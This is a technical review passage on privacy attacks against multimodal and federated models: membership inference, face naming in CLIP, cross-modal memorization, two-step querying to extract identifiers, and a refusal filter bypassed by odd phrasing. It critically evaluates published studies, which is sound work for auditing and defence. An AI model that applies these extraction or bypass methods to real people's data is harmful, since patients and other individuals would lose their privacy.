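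Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. This blocks attacks that need one participant's update, including DAGER when many participants contribute. It should not stop the new attack, which starts from the average that every participant receives, although Shrikanth and colleagues did not test the attack against secure aggregation. According to *Dealing Doubt* (2024), dishonest participants can get around secure aggregation and isolate the gradient of a single record. A server can do this by sending altered weights, but *TIGER* (2026) notes that participants who inspect the model may notice the changes.

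Other changes to the updates had mixed effects. Limiting the size of the gradient did not help, because it leaves the relative sizes of the gradient's values unchanged. Adding random noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested, but the experiment did not measure how much accuracy the model lost. Recovery also fell to zero with FedAdam, a different rule for updating the weights, though Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for that rule might succeed.

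### Speech updates and personal traits

A model update can reveal a speaker's traits even if nobody can reconstruct the recording. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that receives a speech-recognition model after one person has fine-tuned it on a single utterance. The attacker fine-tunes copies of the original model on public recordings of speakers whose traits are known. The attacker summarizes each block of weights in every copy by its mean, spread, minimum and maximum, then averages these summaries for each group of speakers who share a trait and checks which average the target's model most resembles.

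| Trait | Accuracy across three models |
|---|---|
| Age, 18–24 or 35–44 | 94–100% |
| Native or non-native accent | 80–100% |
| Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 59–81% |
| Calm or angry | 52–83% |
| Male or female | 46–64% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time. In the age and accent tests, everyone read the same passage, so the attack could not rely on differences in wording. But the samples were small, with 70 speakers for age and 15 for dysarthria. The attack also requires seeing one person's update from one utterance, which secure aggregation would prevent.

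Sex leaked surprisingly little, given that it is among the easiest traits to hear. Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that the original training data already covered male and female voices well, so neither required a distinctive change to the weights, while unfamiliar accents did. To test this, they first trained one model on 137 recordings covering ten accents. The attack's success rate for each of those accents then fell from at least 90% to no more than 20%. Accents missing from that extra training remained easy to identify, so a clinician with an uncommon accent may get the least protection.

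## How facts learned in one modality come out in another

Cross-modal leakage is the disclosure in one modality of information that entered the system in another. It can happen in three ways:

- A model trains on a photograph of a patient together with a name, and later gives the name to someone who types a description of the patient.
- A model retains the link between two items, such as a voice and the words it spoke, so that someone who holds both can find out whether they were paired in the training data.
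- A user gives the model a scanned form or a recording, and the model copies private details from it into a written answer.

Facts that cross between modalities after training are the hardest to trace, because the leaked answer may share no words with the training text. Facts can cross between languages in a similar way. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on personal data in English and retrieved it with questions in five other languages. A defence that cut their leakage score by 23.2% in English cut it by only 10.0–13.8% in the other languages.

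### From a photograph to a description

When a vision-language model trains on a photograph paired with a name, its weights change so that its internal representation of the photograph leads to the name. If a typed description produces a similar representation, it will tend to lead to the name too.

Suppose a model represents each input by two numbers. Anna Weber's photograph gives (0.8, 0.6), and training sets the weights for her name to the same values. The photograph then scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1 for her name. A description of her that gives (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, although the model never trained on it, and a description of someone else that gives (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. A description of her scores lower if its representation is further from the photograph's, for example because it leaves out what is distinctive about her face.

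Developers work to create this similarity because a model that could not connect pictures with words would be of little use. Speech models show a comparable overlap. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports that as a model processes a spoken sentence, the written form becomes readable from the model's internal representations, and that models in which this happens more tend to recall spoken facts better.

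### Names for faces in CLIP

The first systematic evidence came from contrastive models, which do nothing but match images with texts. In 2022, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, tested whether such a model could put a name to a face:

1. The attacker collects up to 30 photographs of a person and a list of 1,000 names that includes the real one.
2. The attacker inserts each name into 21 phrases, such as "a photo of" followed by the name.
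3. For each photograph and phrase, the model picks the name whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.
4. If the real name wins on most photographs for at least one phrase, the attacker concludes that the model trained on captioned pictures of that person.

A model that had never encountered the person and picked names at random would pass at most 2.1% of the time.

To respect people's privacy, Hintersdorf and colleagues tested actors instead of private individuals. They trained their own models on 2.8 million image-text pairs with the names removed, to better approximate the situation of an unknown person. They then added between 1 and 75 captioned photographs of each of 100 actors and left out another 100 actors. With 75 photographs per actor, the test identified more than 95% of the included actors and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the others. With ten photographs, it identified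 about two thirds of the included actors, and with one photograph, it still identified 24.9% on one of the models.

They also attacked public models trained on 400 million pairs. The test detected more than 69% of the actors who appeared fewer than 300 times in the training data, with no false positives. But they could find only eight actors missing from that dataset, and even a test with a 31% false-positive rate would make no errors on eight people about once in twenty tries. The controlled experiment is therefore better evidence.

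The 24.9% figure is probably too high for a private person with one captioned photograph online, because that training set was less than a hundredth the size of the public models' and so each picture had more influence. The attacker also needs a list of candidate names that includes the right one. A stranger in the street is therefore fairly safe from this attack, but an attacker with a photograph taken in a clinic's waiting room and the clinic's patient list already has the candidate names.

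### Details the caption leaves out

Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, asked whether an attacker could use a caption to recover details of a training image that the caption doesn't mention. Suppose a training photograph with the caption "Breakfast at home" shows toast, a jug and a wheelchair. An attacker computes the caption's embedding and looks for the closest images in a separate public collection. If those images show wheelchairs, the model may have retained a detail of the original photograph.

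It may also have learned that breakfast pictures in its training data often include wheelchairs. To rule this out, Jayaraman and colleagues trained two models, A and B, on separate random samples from the same source. Only A's sample contained the photograph. Any general association between breakfasts and wheelchairs should be about equally strong in both, so B shows how much the caption reveals without memorization. They then counted how often each model retrieved more of the original photograph's objects:

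gap = (records on which A does better − records on which B does better) / all records

Without memorization, A and B would be interchangeable and the gap would be close to zero. For models trained on 10 million pairs, the gap was 9.2%. This would happen, for example, if A did better on 40% of the records, B did better on 30.8%, and the two tied on the rest.

The average gap shrank as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs, but it varied widely between records. For the most exposed records, A's scores for recovering objects could be more than 30 percentage points above B's. Training also made 200 passes through the data, which favours memorization, although some memorization was still present after 20 passes. Hiding a random 30% of the words in each caption during training cut the gap from 9.2% to 3.8%, but also lowered accuracy on a standard image-recognition test from 25.2%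 to 24.1%.

*Captured by Captions* (2025) points out that the measure is incomplete because it counts objects but ignores where they are in the picture. The measure also requires a public collection that resembles the training data. At first, researchers couldn't apply it to models that other people had released, because nobody had a matching model B. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues later estimated the ordinary associations without training a model B, and found that released open models usually memorize less on average than similar models trained on part of the same data.

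### One hundred invented people

Unlike a contrastive model, which can only rank candidates, a vision-language model can state what it has learned. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, measured how well Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, could recall facts in one modality after learning them in another. They invented 100 people, each with a unique name and a unique combination of features such as age, hairstyle, clothing and background. For each person, software generated 100 pictures and 100 written descriptions for training, plus one of each for testing.

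The researchers trained some models to name the person in a picture and others to name the person in a description. They tested every model on both tasks. The table shows results for the smallest model (4 billion parameters), from runs in which it also learned one other fact about each person.

| Training material | Correct name from a new picture | Correct name from a new description |
|---|---|---|
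| Descriptions only | 35–36% | 100% |
| Pictures only | 100% | 62–68% |

Guessing at random among the 100 names would be right 1% of the time, so a large part of what the models learned had transferred between modalities. More transferred from pictures to text than from text to pictures. That direction is worse for a hospital, because anyone can type a description without first having to obtain a picture.

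A success rate of 35% means that the model fully identifies about 35 of every 100 people and gives a wrong name for the other 65. An attacker may not know which answers are correct, which limits the damage unless other information, such as the model's token probabilities, helps to identify them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. The larger models learned more in both modalities after the same amount of training, but the ratio between the two barely changed. Varying the pictures and descriptions instead of repeating a single one also raised accuracy without improving the ratio. Adding an instruction to recall knowledge from the other modality did not help either.

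Two of their results should concern developers who monitor only the modality they train on. Accuracy in the other modality kept rising after the trained one had reached nearly 100%, so further training could increase the leak without visibly changing the model's performance on its main task. Transfer also improved when the researchers added captioned pictures of other invented people, though not when they added captioned everyday photographs. They propose adding such pictures to make models more consistent, but doing so also makes the leak worse. A hospital archive of scans with matching reports contains this kind of paired material.

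The experiment probably makes transfer easier than it would be for real patients. The pictures and descriptions came from the same lists of features, so "a laughing man with long red hair and a pink shirt, in front of mountains" might fit only one of the 100 people. A description of a real patient would fit many people, and the patient would have changed clothes since the photograph.

### Asking in two steps

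The additional fact was a random three-digit "favorite number", which stood in for identifiers such as social security numbers that models often refuse to discuss. In some runs, the model learned to connect faces or descriptions with names, and names with numbers, but never faces or descriptions with numbers. The researchers then gave it a face or description and asked for the number directly. An attacker could instead ask for the name first and then for that person's number. The last column of the table estimates the accuracy of this approach by multiplying the measured accuracies of the two steps.

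| Names learned from | Attacker starts with | Number, asked directly | Number, asked in two steps (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | A description | 11% | 99% |
| Descriptions | A picture | 5% | 36% |
| Pictures | A description | 27% | 63% |
| Pictures | A picture | 65% | 99% |

Wen and colleagues call the poor direct results a "multi-hop curse", because the model has learned both links but often fails to combine them. An attacker can combine them by asking a second question. Auditors who only ask for the sensitive detail directly would therefore greatly underestimate the exposure.

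### Removing a fact in only one modality

If a fact is available through both pictures and text, a developer who wants to remove it has to check both. To test this, Wen and colleagues gave every person a new name, trained the model further using either pictures or descriptions, and measured how far accuracy on the old names fell. They chose this method after a more common one, which raises the loss on the data to be forgotten, damaged the models too much.

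Removing names through the modality in which the model had learned them reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both modalities, presumably because the other modality had depended on the same learned link. When the names were removed through the other modality, the effect was uneven. A model that had learned names from pictures and then trained on descriptions with new names mostly stopped giving the old names for descriptions, but still gave many of them for pictures.

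A hospital could easily make this mistake. Suppose a patient withdraws consent, and the developer retrains the model on corrected text and tests it with typed questions. The model passes, but a photograph of the patient still produces the name. The experiment replaced names instead of deleting them, so other unlearning methods may behave differently. Any method would still need testing with both text and images.

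### Information that appears only in pixels

Developers often clean training data by searching the text for names, phone numbers and forbidden subjects. This search cannot find a patient's name printed in the corner of an ultrasound image. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in filters for explicit images, which miss any image whose caption does not mention the explicit content.

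During training, the loss for a vision-language model of this kind covers the words of the answer, not the picture. Wen and colleagues tested whether a number printed on a picture can still do harm when the model never has to read it. They printed each person's favorite number on that person's training pictures but taught the model only to give names. They then printed either the right number or another person's number on new pictures and compared the model's loss on the name.

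After 100 passes, the loss distinguished right numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.70. Both kinds of number had appeared in training, so familiarity alone would not explain the difference. The model had retained some of the connection between number and person, probably because the number reliably predicted the name.

Direct attempts to make the model state the numbers almost always failed. This leak could give some evidence to an attacker who already has a photograph and a short list of possible numbers, but very little to one who has neither. It is therefore more a membership risk than an extraction risk. To prevent it, a developer would need to search the pictures as well as the text.

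### Models that can draw what they cannot describe

Some recent models both interpret and generate images, so they can reveal facts in pictures as well as in text. Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine well-known film posters from memory, and separately to describe them. The pictures failed about 6% of the content checks, and the descriptions failed about 45%. Most errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details, not omissions.

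The pattern also held in two open models trained to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew hair and eye colour, hairstyle and accessories fairly accurately, but on multiple-choice questions about the same features they did little better than the roughly 20% expected from guessing. Training had changed only the language model at the core of each system, so the information used to draw the features was stored in the same weights that produced the wrong answers.

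In October 2026, Li, Hong and colleagues ran a test that resembles the leak of an identifier, reported in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* They taught three models to draw the sports jerseys of 50 fictional players. The captions gave the players' names, and the jersey numbers appeared only in the pictures. In a later version, the models also saw worked examples for 25 of the players, in which the answer included drawing the jersey and reading the number off it. The last column shows how the models then did on the other 25 when drawing the jersey before answering.

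| Model | Draws the right number | States it when asked in text | Draws first, then states it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-Omni | 72% | 2% | 36% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 88% | 0% | 20% |

Someone who tested SenseNova-U1's privacy using only written questions would have concluded that it had retained none of the 50 numbers, but an attacker could ask the model for the pictures and read 44 of the numbers from them.

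The experiments tested recall in different directions, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the easy transfer from pictures to text in Gemma 3. Wen and colleagues gave Gemma 3 a description and asked for a name, while Aerni and Li and their colleagues gave their models a name and asked for a detail. Gemma 3 also did badly when given a name. After learning to give the favorite number for a picture or a description, it could give the number for a name no more than 8% of the time. The training also differed, since Gemma 3 learned to recognize pictures and the other models learned to produce them. An attacker may therefore be able to get a name from a description but not a description from a name.

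Transfer from text to generated images is also weak. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that training two models to answer questions with edited facts hardly changed the images they generated.

### Typed and spoken questions

Speech models have a similar gap. In *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only text to teach 14,267 facts to Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts text and sound. The model answered 91.9% of typed questions exactly right, but only 15.2% of the same questions asked in a synthetic voice.

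Mishearing does not seem to explain the whole gap. The researchers could use the model's internal representation of a spoken question to pick out the matching typed question among 600 about half the time, compared with 0.17% by chance. A small add-on that adjusts one internal representation, without changing any weights, recovered a substantial part of the missing answers, including answers to questions not used to build it. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related difference in another model, SpiritLM, where the internal steps that retrieve a fact from a typed prompt had a much weaker effect when the prompt was spoken.

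Neither experiment trained a model on facts in recordings and then tested it in text, which is the direction that matters most for a dictated medical note. But both show that testing in only one modality can be misleading. A hospital that tested only its voice assistant might conclude that the model had retained little of its training data, even though typed questions would recover most of it.

### Protection or a weaker leak

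Incomplete transfer between modalities reduces accidental disclosure. A clinician who asks an ordinary written question is unlikely to receive a number that the model can reproduce only in an image. But incomplete transfer is poor protection against an attacker who can choose between text, images and speech, or who can ask in several steps.

It also makes safeguards less reliable. Aerni and colleagues taught a model to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word but 24% of those that used the odd phrase. A model trained to refuse requests for a patient by name might still draw the patient if the request used a case number instead.

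Someone with the weights may be able to go further, because a fact that never appears in an answer can still leave a trace in them. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed single colours and shapes from the material that taught a model to answer questions about pictures, but left them in the material that taught it to draw. The model could not answer questions about the missing colour or shape. With further training, it learned to do so faster than a model that had never encountered that colour or shape. This further training supplied the missing concept, so the experiment shows that learning to draw had left something useful in the model, but not that an attacker could recover an unknown fact.

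Li and colleagues came closer to that. Training on worked examples for half of their fictional cases also improved written answers about the other half, whose details had appeared only in pictures. For badge shapes, where guessing would be right 20% of the time, GLM-Omni reached 64% accuracy and SenseNova-U1 84% without drawing anything first. An attacker who knows some patients' details might try to use them in the same way to extract other patients' records. However, the researchers mixed the examples into the original training, whereas an attacker would have to add them afterwards. Written answers also improved for shapes, which had only five possible values, but stayed at 0% for jersey numbers and book titles, so a diagnosis from a short list may be easier to extract than a telephone number.

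## Membership inference on paired images, text and sound

When a hospital trains a model on chest scans paired with their reports, someone outside the hospital may hold a scan, its report or both. The question of whether this data was used in training can then refer to the scan, the report or the pair.

| Question | What the attacker holds | A fair non-member for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on this scan, with any text? | The scan | A scan from the same archive that the developer left out |
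| Did it train on this report, with any image? | The report | A report from the same archive that the developer left out |
| Did it train on these two together? | Both | A scan and a report that both appeared in training, but never together |
| Did it train on anything about this person? | A name | The name of a patient whom the developer left out |

The answers can differ. If the developer replaced the hospital's reports with machine-written captions, the scan is a member but the original pair is not. The third question matters even when both halves are public, for example when the pair is a photograph posted under a pseudonym and the real name of the person in it. It is also the hardest to test, because both halves of each non-member pair must have been in the training data, but not together. Most studies use non-member pairs in which neither half was in training, so a high score doesn't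 show whether the attack detected the image, the text or the combination.

Vision-language models complicate membership inference further because developers train their parts on different data, so an image can be a member at one stage and a non-member at the next. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a test model whose image encoder was trained on about 2.3 billion pairs. Its projector was trained on 558,000 pairs, and the final stage used 665,000 conversations.

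### Similarity scores for contrastive models

Contrastive training raises the similarity between the two items in each training pair, so the simplest attack labels a pair a member if its similarity exceeds a threshold. This has the same weakness as using low loss to identify training text, because an accurate caption will have a high similarity to its picture whether or not the model trained on them.

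In *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, Gomez (2026) examined whether published attacks detect membership or only a difference between datasets. Many earlier tests took members from one web collection and non-members from another. Gomez repeated such a test, then built CLIP-MIA-Bench, in which both groups come from one shuffled collection and are processed the same way. The table compares the AUCs for two models of the same design, each trained on about 400 million pairs.

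| Score | Different datasets | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline that reads only the captions | 0.984 | 0.501 |
| Similarity of the pair | 0.759 | 0.511 |
| Similarity averaged over altered copies of the image | 0.790 | 0.513 |
| Classifier trained on likely members and known non-members | 0.935 | 0.501 |
| Similarity with random parts of the network switched off | 0.983 | 0.526 |
| Loss and gradient size | 0.888 | 0.535 |

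On the different datasets, the blind baseline clearly beat four of the five attacks and roughly matched the fifth, so the high scores in that column are not evidence of leakage.

Once members and non-members came from the same source, every attack fell close to chance. The best one, which needs the model's weights, identified 1.75% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Gomez counts it as the only attack reliably above chance, but the stated uncertainty of 0.006 suggests that the 0.526 in the row above is also slightly above chance.

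Scale explains much of the drop. In each pass through N pairs, one pair supplies only 1/N of the update, so its influence after T passes is at most proportional to T/N. Under simplifying assumptions, Gomez derives a limit on the average similarity gap Δ between members and non-members:

Δ ≤ 2ηTL / (τN)

Here η is the step size, L limits how fast the similarity can change with the weights, and τ is a constant in the training loss. If similarities in both groups follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ, then

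AUC = Φ(Δ / (√2 × σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gomez trained three models for 32 passes each. The AUC of the similarity attack was 0.941 with 4 million pairs, 0.625 with 40 million and 0.511 with 400 million. Dividing the gap behind 0.625 by ten gives a predicted AUC of 0.513, close to the measured value. Multiplying it by ten predicts 0.999, well above 0.941, so the formula with a fixed σ works better for large datasets than for small ones.

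A hospital with 50,000 scans is at the more exposed end of this scale. The limit also applies only to the similarity between a whole image and a whole caption. It doesn't rule out the attacks in the previous section that match names to faces, and CLIP-MIA-Bench could not have tested those attacks well because its developers blurred the faces.

### Auditing with a name alone

An auditor who wants to check whether a model trained on someone's face may not be allowed to submit the face. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, propose a method called UMID that uses only the name or another written description:

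1. The auditor computes the embedding of the name.
2. Starting from random noise, the auditor adjusts an artificial image or sound until its embedding is as similar as possible to that of the name, and repeats this from many starting points.
3. The auditor records the average similarity reached and how much the resulting embeddings vary.
4. Four anomaly detectors compare these two numbers with those for 100 strings of gibberish. If at least three detectors find the name unusual, the auditor calls it a member.

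The search resembles model inversion, but the auditor needs only the two statistics, not a recognizable face. The search requires gradients, so in practice the auditor needs the model's weights.

On CLIP-style models with one photograph per person, UMID was right 91.7% of the time when the image encoder was ResNet-50 and 68.4% when it was ViT-B/32. On sound-and-text models, it was right 91.3% of the time for LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and 81.8% for the more varied Common Voice. Cheng and colleagues trained all these models themselves, so the results may not hold for models trained on hundreds of millions of pairs.

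UMID's false positives matter more than its accuracy suggests. The precision and recall for ResNet-50 imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of people outside the training data. If one name in 100 were a member, only about 6% of the flagged names would be members. In a separate test with fewer members, Cheng and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3.2% while catching 90% of members. At those rates, and with one member in 100, about 22% of the flagged names would be members.

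It is also odd that more photographs did not help. Accuracy on ResNet-50 was 90.3% with 75 photographs per person instead of one, whereas repetition greatly improved results on the face-naming test in the previous section. The 100 member names may differ from the 100 others in some way unrelated to training, which could be tested by running a blind classifier on the names alone.

### Token probabilities given an image

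A vision-language model's loss covers only words, so an attacker measures how well the model predicts a text when it also receives the picture:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | image, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The text can be the original caption or question, or a description the model has just written. Scores such as Min-K% use the token probabilities of this text as they do for ordinary text.

In *Lost in Modality*, Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2025) tested whether adding the picture makes membership easier to detect. They applied six text-based scores to four open models from the DeepSeek-VL and InternVL families. Members were questions from the training set of ScienceQA, a collection of illustrated school science questions, and non-members came from its test set. All 48 AUCs, with and without pictures, were between 0.473 and 0.530.

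Tong and colleagues describe a slight advantage from adding pictures, but their experiment gives no good evidence that pictures help the attacker. The average increase in AUC over all the scores and models is about 0.002. It comes entirely from the DeepSeek models, where it averages 0.009, while the InternVL models show a small decrease. Several of the DeepSeek increases start below 0.5, such as one from 0.482 to 0.502. An AUC of 0.482 separates the groups as well as 0.518 does, but in the opposite direction, so this change moves the score closer to guessing.

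The researchers then took non-members from AI2D, a collection of science diagrams. Adding pictures lowered the AUC of one score on DeepSeek-VL from 0.715 to 0.409, and that of another from 0.442 to 0.295. Tong and colleagues interpret such drops as the picture masking the membership signal. But an AUC of 0.295 still indicates strong separation, since an attacker who swaps the labels would get 0.705. The pictures changed which dataset the model predicted more easily, and because the two datasets differ in content and style, the AUCs don't measure membership with or without pictures.

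#### Attacks that read only the answer

Commercial services often return no token probabilities. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that works without them. It asks the model to describe a picture, then uses a separate CLIP model to measure how well the description fits. The attack assumes that the model describes pictures from its training data more accurately than other pictures. On LLaVA-1.5 its AUC was 0.821, higher than that of any tested attack that used token probabilities.

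However, the test used VL-MIA/Flickr, whose non-member photographs are newer than its member photographs. Miyamoto and colleagues separated the same two groups with an AUC of 0.949 from the pictures alone, without querying a vision-language model. The attack also scored almost the same on two unrelated commercial models, 0.736 on GPT-4 and 0.738 on Claude 3. Such similar scores would be expected if older photographs are easier to describe or easier for CLIP to match. Running the attack on a model that certainly trained on neither group would show whether it detects membership or only differences between the photographs.

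*DistractMIA* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2026) inserts an unrelated object into the picture and measures how much this changes the description. Its AUC of 0.916 for groups of ten pictures comes from the same flawed test set. On Miyamoto and colleagues' better-matched pictures, attacks that use the model's probabilities performed about as well as guessing.

### Denoising error under altered prompts

For an image generator, the natural score is the denoising error, but some pictures are easy to denoise whether or not the model trained on them. An attacker can cancel much of this variation in difficulty by comparing the errors for the same noisy picture under different captions. If the model trained on the original pair, other captions should rarely give a lower error than the original caption.

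Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, turn this into a score called LoFIT. Let r be the model's error with the original caption, and δ the change in its prediction when the attacker substitutes another caption. The score is

v = (r · δ) / ‖δ‖

averaged over many captions and noise levels. A negative v means that a small step toward the other caption's prediction would reduce the error. Suppose a picture had only two numbers and the error was r = (0.3, 0.4). If another caption changes the prediction by δ = (0, −1), then v = −0.4, so the original caption leaves room for improvement, as is typical of a non-member. If the change is (0.4, −0.3), then v = 0 and a small step does not help.

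An older attack compares the total squared errors instead. In the first case, the other caption's error is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the original. The original caption therefore looks better overall, and the comparison doesn't show that a small step would have helped.

The table gives AUCs for versions of Stable Diffusion. The last column is for attackers who have the picture but must use a machine-written caption.

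| Model and data | Denoising error alone | LoFIT, original caption | LoFIT, machine-written caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on Flickr30k | 0.524 | 0.935 | 0.641 |
| Fine-tuned on COCO | 0.527 | 0.954 | 0.669 |
| Fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures | 0.576 | 0.896 | 0.621 |
| Pretrained only | 0.527 | 0.602 | 0.546 |

For the fine-tuned models, Cha and colleagues split each dataset at random, so a difference between datasets cannot explain these results. They trained the models intensively, with roughly 32 to 123 passes through the data. On the pretrained model, LoFIT identified only 10.1% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, about twice the rate expected from random guessing.

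The original caption makes a large difference after fine-tuning. An insurer with a patient's scan and the exact report would have far better evidence that the scan was in the training data than one with the scan alone. The exact wording may matter less for video. *VidLeaks* (2026) reports that machine-written captions sometimes worked better than the originals, perhaps because the originals were too brief to make the model reproduce what it had memorized.

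LoFIT needs access to the noise predictions, which ordinary image services do not provide. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, use only finished pictures. They rewrite the caption in several ways, generate pictures from each version, and measure how closely the best matches resemble the candidate picture. They expect the resemblance to persist across the rewordings if the candidate was in the training data.

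They report AUCs of about 0.66 on three early versions of Stable Diffusion and 0.67 on version 3.5. For groups of 30 pictures, the AUC exceeded 0.95. Cha and colleagues obtained 0.571 when they ran the method on one of the early versions, and between 0.502 and 0.519 on their fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 models. LoFIT showed that the fine-tuned models had retained a great deal about their training pairs, so a method that detects memorization should score higher on them than on the early version.

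The test set for version 3.5 raises another doubt. Qi and colleagues took its non-members from photographs published since January 2025 and found that a simple classifier could hardly separate them from the members. But one rival attack had an AUC of 0.347 and plain denoising error had an AUC of 0.421, both far enough below 0.5 to suggest that the two groups still differ in how easy they are to denoise.

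### Recordings and transcripts

Audio offers even more clues unrelated to membership, including the microphone, the room, background noise and recording length. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how much these clues contribute. They attacked two open models with documented training data, Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo. For each recording, the model wrote its own transcript or description. The researchers then computed 30 scores from the token probabilities and trained a simple classifier to combine them.

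They also trained three blind baselines. One used metadata such as duration and file size, one used the words, and one used acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness. The table shows the AUCs for all eight datasets.

| Dataset | Attack on Audio Flamingo 3 | Attack on Music Flamingo | Blind: file facts | Blind: words | Blind: acoustics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 0.938 | 0.709 | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.998 |
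| GigaSpeech | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.719 | 0.756 | 0.789 |
| TED-LIUM | 0.700 | 0.689 | 0.649 | 0.857 | 0.987 |
| VoxPopuli | 0.620 | 0.681 | 0.551 | 0.603 | 0.667 |
| NSynth | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.527 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| CochlScene | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.523 | 0.653 | 0.593 |
| Clotho | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.511 | 0.471 | 0.482 |
| SPGISpeech | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.520 |

On LibriSpeech, the attack's score of 0.938 is weak evidence of a serious leak, because acoustic measurements alone reach 0.998. When the researchers ran the attack on training recordings from two different datasets, it separated some of these groups perfectly, although every recording was a member. On the two best-matched datasets, Clotho and SPGISpeech, the attack did little or no better than guessing.

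The GigaSpeech result is harder to interpret. The attack beat each blind baseline by about 0.09 or more, and some of that margin could come from membership. But GigaSpeech's training and test parts follow different transcription standards, and a large audio model may detect differences that the three simple classifiers used as baselines miss.

#### Memory of who said what

Dong and colleagues then altered the recordings in four datasets they considered relatively clean, replacing the sound with silence, random noise or a synthetic version. For speech, the synthetic version had the same words in a standard voice.

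| Dataset and model | Original | Silence | Noise | Synthetic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxPopuli, Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.620 | 0.521 | 0.539 | 0.484 |
| VoxPopuli, Music Flamingo | 0.681 | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.498 |
| SPGISpeech, Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.519 | 0.494 | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| SPGISpeech, Music Flamingo | 0.507 | 0.503 | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| NSynth, Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.488 | not tested |
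| NSynth, Music Flamingo | 0.621 | 0.481 | 0.490 | not tested |

They conclude that the models memorize only the link between a speaker and an utterance, not the words or the voice alone. If so, someone could find out whether a particular patient's dictated interview was in the training data, even if the words were common.

The VoxPopuli result does not establish this. Its acoustic baseline was already 0.667, and using a standard voice removes the original microphone, room and background noise as well as the speaker. The attack would therefore fall to chance even if it had detected only differences in recording conditions. Silence and noise are even weaker tests, because a model's transcript of silence contains no information about the original recording.

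The low correlations between the attack's scores and the acoustic baseline's on VoxPopuli, only 0.07 and 0.08, do favour Dong and colleagues. Two otherwise unrelated scores with these AUCs would correlate at about 0.06 to 0.09 because both partly predict which recordings are members. The attack was therefore probably not using the same acoustic differences as the baseline. It may have detected membership or some other difference between members and non-members.

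NSynth is a more direct problem for their reading. It contains notes played on musical instruments and no speech, yet its scores collapsed in the same way, so a memory of who said what cannot have caused that drop.

That leaves SPGISpeech, the best-matched speech dataset, where the original scores exceed 0.5 by 0.019 and 0.007. With 1,000 to 2,500 recordings in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.008 to 0.013. Dong and colleagues report that the differences between the original and altered recordings are statistically significant across repeated runs, but rerunning the analysis on the same recordings does not remove the uncertainty from sampling them.

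A better experiment would use voices and sentences from the training data and change only how they are paired. Suppose Anna and Omar each contributed one sentence to the training data. A researcher could use voice cloning to produce Anna's voice saying her own sentence and Anna's voice saying Omar's. Both recordings would be artificial, so cloning flaws would affect them equally. If the model had stored the link between Anna's voice and her sentence, that pairing should score higher, and the difference should disappear for speakers outside the training data.

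### Pairing and the size of the risk

One argument that pairing increases the risk is that it gives the attacker more places to look for signs of membership. *The Hidden Risk*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studies federated learning on several modalities, where one modality usually dominates what the model learns. Attacking only the part of the model that handles the dominant modality worked about as well as attacking the whole model and took fewer resources. Different modalities also exposed different members, so the researchers choose which modality to attack for each record.

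A membership test that combines two modalities should be compared with a single-modality test at the same false-positive rate. Suppose a test on scans and a test on reports each catch 5% of members at a 0.5% false-positive rate, with no overlap. Together they catch 10%, but their combined false-positive rate may be 1%. If the scan test alone would catch 8% at a 1% false-positive rate, adding the report test gains 2 percentage points, not 5.

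The best evidence that a known image-caption pair exposes more than the image alone comes from attacks on fine-tuned image generators, which reached AUCs of about 0.9 or higher with the pair and 0.62 to 0.67 with only the image. This does not prove that the models stored the pairing, because nobody tested training images with captions that belonged to other training images. Whether the models stored it makes little difference to an attacker who has the right caption.

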